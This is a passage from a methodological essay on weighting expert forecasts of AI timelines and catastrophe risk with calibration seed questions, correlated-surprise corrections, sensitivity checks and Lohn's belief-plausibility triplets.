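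Six seeds are retrodictions about accidents and safeguards in other technologies. In the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth round, some forecasters doubted that AI would ever kill a tenth of humanity, because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Past accidents cannot show whether they are right about AI, but they can show how well an expert judges the way institutions respond to warnings:

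> Of the safety recommendations that the US National Transportation Safety Board sent to the aviation regulator from 2000 to 2009, for what percentage had the board recorded acceptable action within five years?

The analyst counts the recommendations in the board's public database on a date fixed in advance. Colson and Cooke suggest subgroups of existing data like this as one source of calibration questions, along with forthcoming reports and unpublished data. Few experts will remember the figure, but they could look it up, so they have to answer under supervision. Questions about AI incidents would be closer to the target but would make worse seeds. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe reported that sources can differ widely on an incident, especially on the damage done, and that it is hard to determine how far AI was responsible.

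The last five seeds use historical series with the names and dates removed. The expert sees the data up to one year and judges the value 20 years later. With invented figures:

> This index shows the use of a technology in one country every two years, with the last year set to 100: 12, 17, 25, 38, 55, 76, 100. What was the index 20 years after the last year shown?

The answer must use the same source and definition as the data shown. Extending the average growth rate gives about 3,400, extending the latest rate gives about 1,600, and someone who thinks nearly everyone already has the technology might say 120. The analyst draws the series at random from a long list, which should include technologies that failed, such as supersonic airliners. Otherwise the list will be mostly successes, because statisticians seldom keep long records of failures.

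The masked series are the only family of seed questions that tests judgement over decades, but they are also the furthest from AI, because hiding the technology's name removes most of what an expert knows about it. They are a last resort in Hanea and Nane's ranking.

| Family | Seeds | Bears on | Main bias | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished trials | 3 | Timelines (skilled work) and risk (misuse) | Insiders may know the results | High: researchers must share results early and keep them secret |
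| Withheld benchmarks | 4 | Timelines | One surprise can move every score | Moderate: someone must write and guard new problems |
| Predictions for 3–12 months | 6 | Timelines (compute, revenue, adoption) and risk (law, opinion, cybercrime) | People who simply extend trends often do well | Low, but final weights take up to a year |
| Accidents and safeguards | 6 | Risk | The analyst chooses the cases | Moderate: days of counting, then supervised sessions |
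| Masked series | 5 | Timelines | Long records favour successful technologies | Moderate: consistent data are hard to find, and sessions need supervision |

Eighteen of the seed questions have answers by the time the panel meets, so the analyst can calculate provisional weights immediately and update them as the six predictions resolve.

### When ten answers share one surprise

Ten of the 24 seeds depend partly on how fast AI is improving: the trials, the benchmarks, and the predictions about compute, revenue and adoption. If AI has improved faster than an expert expected, the ten true values might fall into the expert's bins as (0,1,4,5), with half of them above the 95% quantile. Then 2N·I(s;p) is 19.1 and the calibration score is about 0.0003, as in the earlier example with the same counts.

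If the ten seed questions carry only as much information as four independent ones, the analyst keeps the observed proportions and replaces N with 4. The statistic is proportional to N, so it falls from 19.1 to 7.6, and the calibration score rises to about 0.054. The same answers now score about 200 times higher and pass a conventional test at the 5% level.

Assuming that the ten seeds are worth only four independent ones is fairly harsh. In the three real studies that Calleo examined, sets of 18 to 21 seeds were worth 11 to 13 independent ones. Forecasts of the trials may also err in the opposite direction from forecasts of the benchmarks, as they did for METR's first programming trial, which would make the ten seeds less alike. But four of the ten are benchmark scores, which tend to rise together when a better model appears.

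The other 14 seeds help less than one might hope. Suppose the same expert does well on them, with bin counts of (1,6,6,1). The counts for the whole set are then (1,7,10,6), and the calibration score is 0.010. The ten AI seeds have a design effect of 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. If the other 14 are independent, the design effect for the whole set is

(10 × 2.5 + 14 × 1) ÷ 24 ≈ 1.6

The 24 seeds are therefore equivalent to about 15 independent ones, and the corrected score is about 0.07. If the ten AI seeds are all equally similar to one another, removing five would leave 19 seeds equivalent to about 16 independent ones. The shorter set would be slightly more informative by this measure because the same surprise would be counted fewer times. An analyst might still start with ten AI seeds, since they are closest to the timeline target and some will probably fail.

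### Too few events to tell 1% from 5%

In the Forecasting Research Institute's ninth round, the median expert gave an AI catastrophe by 2050 a 1% chance if progress up to 2030 is slow and a 5% chance if it is rapid. A client might want to know whether people who say 1% or people who say 5% are usually right about rare disasters. Seed questions could show this only if there were a great many of them. Suppose an expert gives each of n independent events a 5% chance. If the expert is right, the probability that none of them happens is

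0.95ⁿ

If the true rate is 5%, the chance that no event happens is 5.1% for 58 events and 4.8% for 59. An analyst therefore needs at least 59 questions, with no occurrence, to reject that rate at the 5% level. If all 24 seeds in the example set were about such events, there would be a 29% chance that none of them happened even if the expert was right. Even with 59 questions, a true rate of 1% gives only a 55% chance that none of the events happens, and a single event would keep the analyst from rejecting 5%.

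The quantile questions do test 5% judgements in one way, because each expert gives the true value a 5% chance of exceeding their top quantile. Over 24 seeds, this should happen about once. If it happens six times, the expert has clearly underestimated how often extreme results occur. If it never happens, the analyst learns little, because that result is plausible whether the true rate is 5% (a 29% chance) or 1% (a 79% chance).

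Longer lists of possible disasters would not solve the problem soon. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports that a panel of 272 experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes within five years. If each risk had exactly a 5% chance and they were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 71%, so five years without one would not be enough to reject the 5% figure. In practice, one event, such as the theft of a powerful model, could cause several of the listed harms, so the 24 risks would provide fewer than 24 independent tests.

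Smaller disasters are more common, but skill at forecasting them may not carry over to the catastrophe question. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. An analyst could score forecasts of such events within a decade or two. But the catastrophe question concerns more than 800 million deaths, and an expert who correctly forecasts how often AI crashes a power grid could still be wrong about whether it can kill that many people.

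### Whom the questions favour

An analyst can influence the weights through the choice of seed questions, even if every question is fair. One who fears AI might fill the accident family with cases in which companies ignored warnings, while a less worried analyst might prefer cases of prompt recalls. Colson and Cooke warn that reviewers will reject the weights if they do not believe performance on the seeds shows who can judge the targets. To limit this influence, a worried expert and a sceptical one could each propose more questions than the study needs, then strike out any of the other's that seem slanted. The analyst would draw the final set at random from the rest. The two experts could not join the panel afterwards, since they would have seen the questions. This is a drawback because participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that people who know both AI and a field such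 as biosecurity are especially rare.

Questions written in January 2027 also favour whoever was right about 2026. An expert who has predicted rapid progress every year for a decade will do well on the AI seeds, and so will one who understands why progress sped up. A set built around METR's first programming trial, in which nearly everyone expected too much of AI, would have rewarded habitual sceptics. Lowering the effective number of seeds reduces the harm from favouring either habit, but only repeating the exercise over several years can show whether an expert was perceptive or lucky.

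Laboratory insiders may do better on some seed questions because they have private information, not because they have better judgement. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's performance. Some employees could therefore have known far more than an outsider when answering a seed question about that performance. The analyst can check for this by scoring everyone again on only the 14 seeds that do not depend on AI progress. If the insiders' weights fall sharply, their lead came from questions on which they may have had private information.

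A forecaster's record on technical questions may not predict their record on political ones either. Nardo, writing in December 2026, judges the technical forecasts in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, to be roughly on track. In the scenario, China also centralises its AI laboratories and computing power by mid-2026, but the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently. Nardo lists questions that now matter for how AI develops, such as whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, and argues that nobody can answer them by extending a trend line.

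Only two seeds in the example set are about politics, the ones on bills and public opinion. More are possible, since Cooke's *Appendix 1. Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination* lists an earlier study with 16 seeds on geopolitics. The analyst could also calculate separate weights for catastrophe and timelines. The catastrophe weights would use the three predictions on law, opinion and cybercrime and the six questions on accidents, and the timeline weights would use the other 15 seeds. Experts would then be weighted by their answers to questions closer to each target, but nine seeds are too few by Hanea and Nane's standard, so the catastrophe weights would be very unstable.

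If a panel included both AI researchers and superforecasters, the analyst would also have to decide how to weight the two groups. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* finds no empirical basis for weighting them. Comparing the groups' average scores in each family of seed questions could provide a little evidence, because individual luck partly averages out. Shared surprises would not average out, so a clear lead in one family would still need confirmation in another.

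### Fixing the rules before anyone answers

Before the panel meets, the analyst should write down every choice that could change the weights: the questions, the resolution rules, the effective number of seeds, the cut-off, and the conditions for discarding a question. Secret seeds cannot be public yet, but the analyst can deposit them with a third party and publish them afterwards. Hanea and Nane recommend publishing all the questions and saying which are predictions and which are retrodictions. They also recommend a trial run in which one or two outside specialists check everything for ambiguous wording.

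If every expert's calibration score is below about one in ten thousand, the classical model may give all the weight to an expert who is still very poorly calibrated. Hanea and Nane think equal weighting is probably a much better choice in such cases. An AI panel could easily score this badly after a year of surprises, so the analyst should commit in advance to using equal weights if that happens, instead of adjusting the formula until the result looks reasonable.

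If panellists answer the seed questions alone but revise their target answers after a discussion, their seed scores measure only part of what produced the final forecast. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes an elicitation that includes discussion, using the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first answers alone and explains the answer in writing, then the group discusses the main disagreements and everyone answers again. An analyst who wants the benefits of discussion should record the target answers both before and after it, and apply the weights to both.

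The results should always show equal and performance weighting side by side. In the Great Lakes study, the two gave similar median estimates of the damage from invasive species, but the equally weighted 90% ranges were 34% wider on average. Showing both lets readers see that the weights affected the forecast's precision much more than its median estimates.

The analyst should then drop one family of seeds at a time and recalculate. Suppose a panel has two experts with equal information scores. The first expects rapid change in everything and gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2030. The second expects slow change and gives 10%. The table shows their bin counts and calibration scores, with no cut-off and no correction for shared surprises.

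| Seeds used | Expert who expects rapid change | Expert who expects slow change | Combined chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (equal weighting) | – | – | 35% |
| All 24 | (5,9,8,2), score 0.041 | (1,7,10,6), score 0.010 | 50% |
| Without the benchmarks | (5,7,6,2), score 0.015 | (1,7,9,3), score 0.38 | 12% |
| Without the masked series | (2,8,7,2), score 0.55 | (1,5,8,5), score 0.016 | 59% |

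Dropping the four benchmark questions changes the combined chance from 50% to 12%. The expert who expects slow change was surprised by three of the four scores, and the expert who expects rapid change guessed too high on most of the masked series. Treating the 24 seeds as 15 independent ones lowers the combined chance only to 45%, so that correction would not have revealed the problem. A real panel would have more experts, but the classical model often gives nearly all the weight to one or two of them, so the result could be just as fragile. The analyst could decide beforehand, for example, to make equal weighting the headline result if dropping any family of seeds moves the forecast by more than ten percentage points.

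The analyst should also recompute the combined forecast with each expert removed in turn, including those with zero weight. In the first ice-sheet study, removing an expert with zero weight lowered the combined forecast's calibration score from 0.7 to 0.3. That expert's answers had helped set the range over which the analysts spread everyone else's probabilities.

### Reporting ignorance separately

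The procedure still produces a single probability for catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that one number hides too much. In his example, you have seen three sides of a die. One has a star and two are blank, and any of the other three could have a star. Going by the sides you have seen, you might put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, but it could be as low as one in six or as high as four in six.

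Lohn calls the first figure, 1/6, Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. The second, 4/6, is Plausibility, or whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against. The difference between them is ignorance. He proposes that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but add two questions: how certain the expert is that the catastrophe will happen, and how certain that it will not. The answers form a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1, and

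Belief = C, Plausibility = C + I, probability = C ÷ (C + N)

Two experts who both give a probability of 25% might have very different triplets, such as [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first expert claims to know everything relevant, while the second has hardly any evidence either way. A government might decide to fund research after hearing from the second expert but not the first. Asking how much each expert expects a near-term answer to change their mind would give similar information, but Lohn's questions are quicker.

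The triplets could also show what a disagreement is about. Lohn considers a group that put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and one that put it at 0.1%. In principle, both could have the same Belief, 0.0005, and differ only in how much evidence they saw against a catastrophe. He thinks this did not happen, because the groups also gave different reasons. The worried group pointed out that more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics argued that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Nobody asked either group to separate ignorance from doubt, so we can't tell from their probabilities whether he is right.

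The arithmetic has some awkward results. If an expert has very little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, such as [0.001, 0, 0.999], Lohn's formula gives a probability of 100%. Combining experts' answers raises more problems. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, higher than either expert's own, because the method treats them as independent sources of evidence. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the combined Belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. AI experts have mostly read the same papers, so treating them as independent would usually be wrong. Lohn offers another method for that case, which works more like an average, and he concedes that the variety of rules and their sometimes paradoxical results are an important shortcoming.

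Seed questions cannot easily reward honest reports of ignorance, because an expert who answered [0, 0, 1] to every question would never be wrong. The classical model discourages this evasion for quantities by giving less weight to very wide ranges, but Lohn proposes no equivalent for triplets. An AI panel could still ask his two questions about catastrophe, where quantiles do not work and the seeds reveal little. The analyst would publish each expert's triplet and probability side by side, without weighting or combining the triplets.
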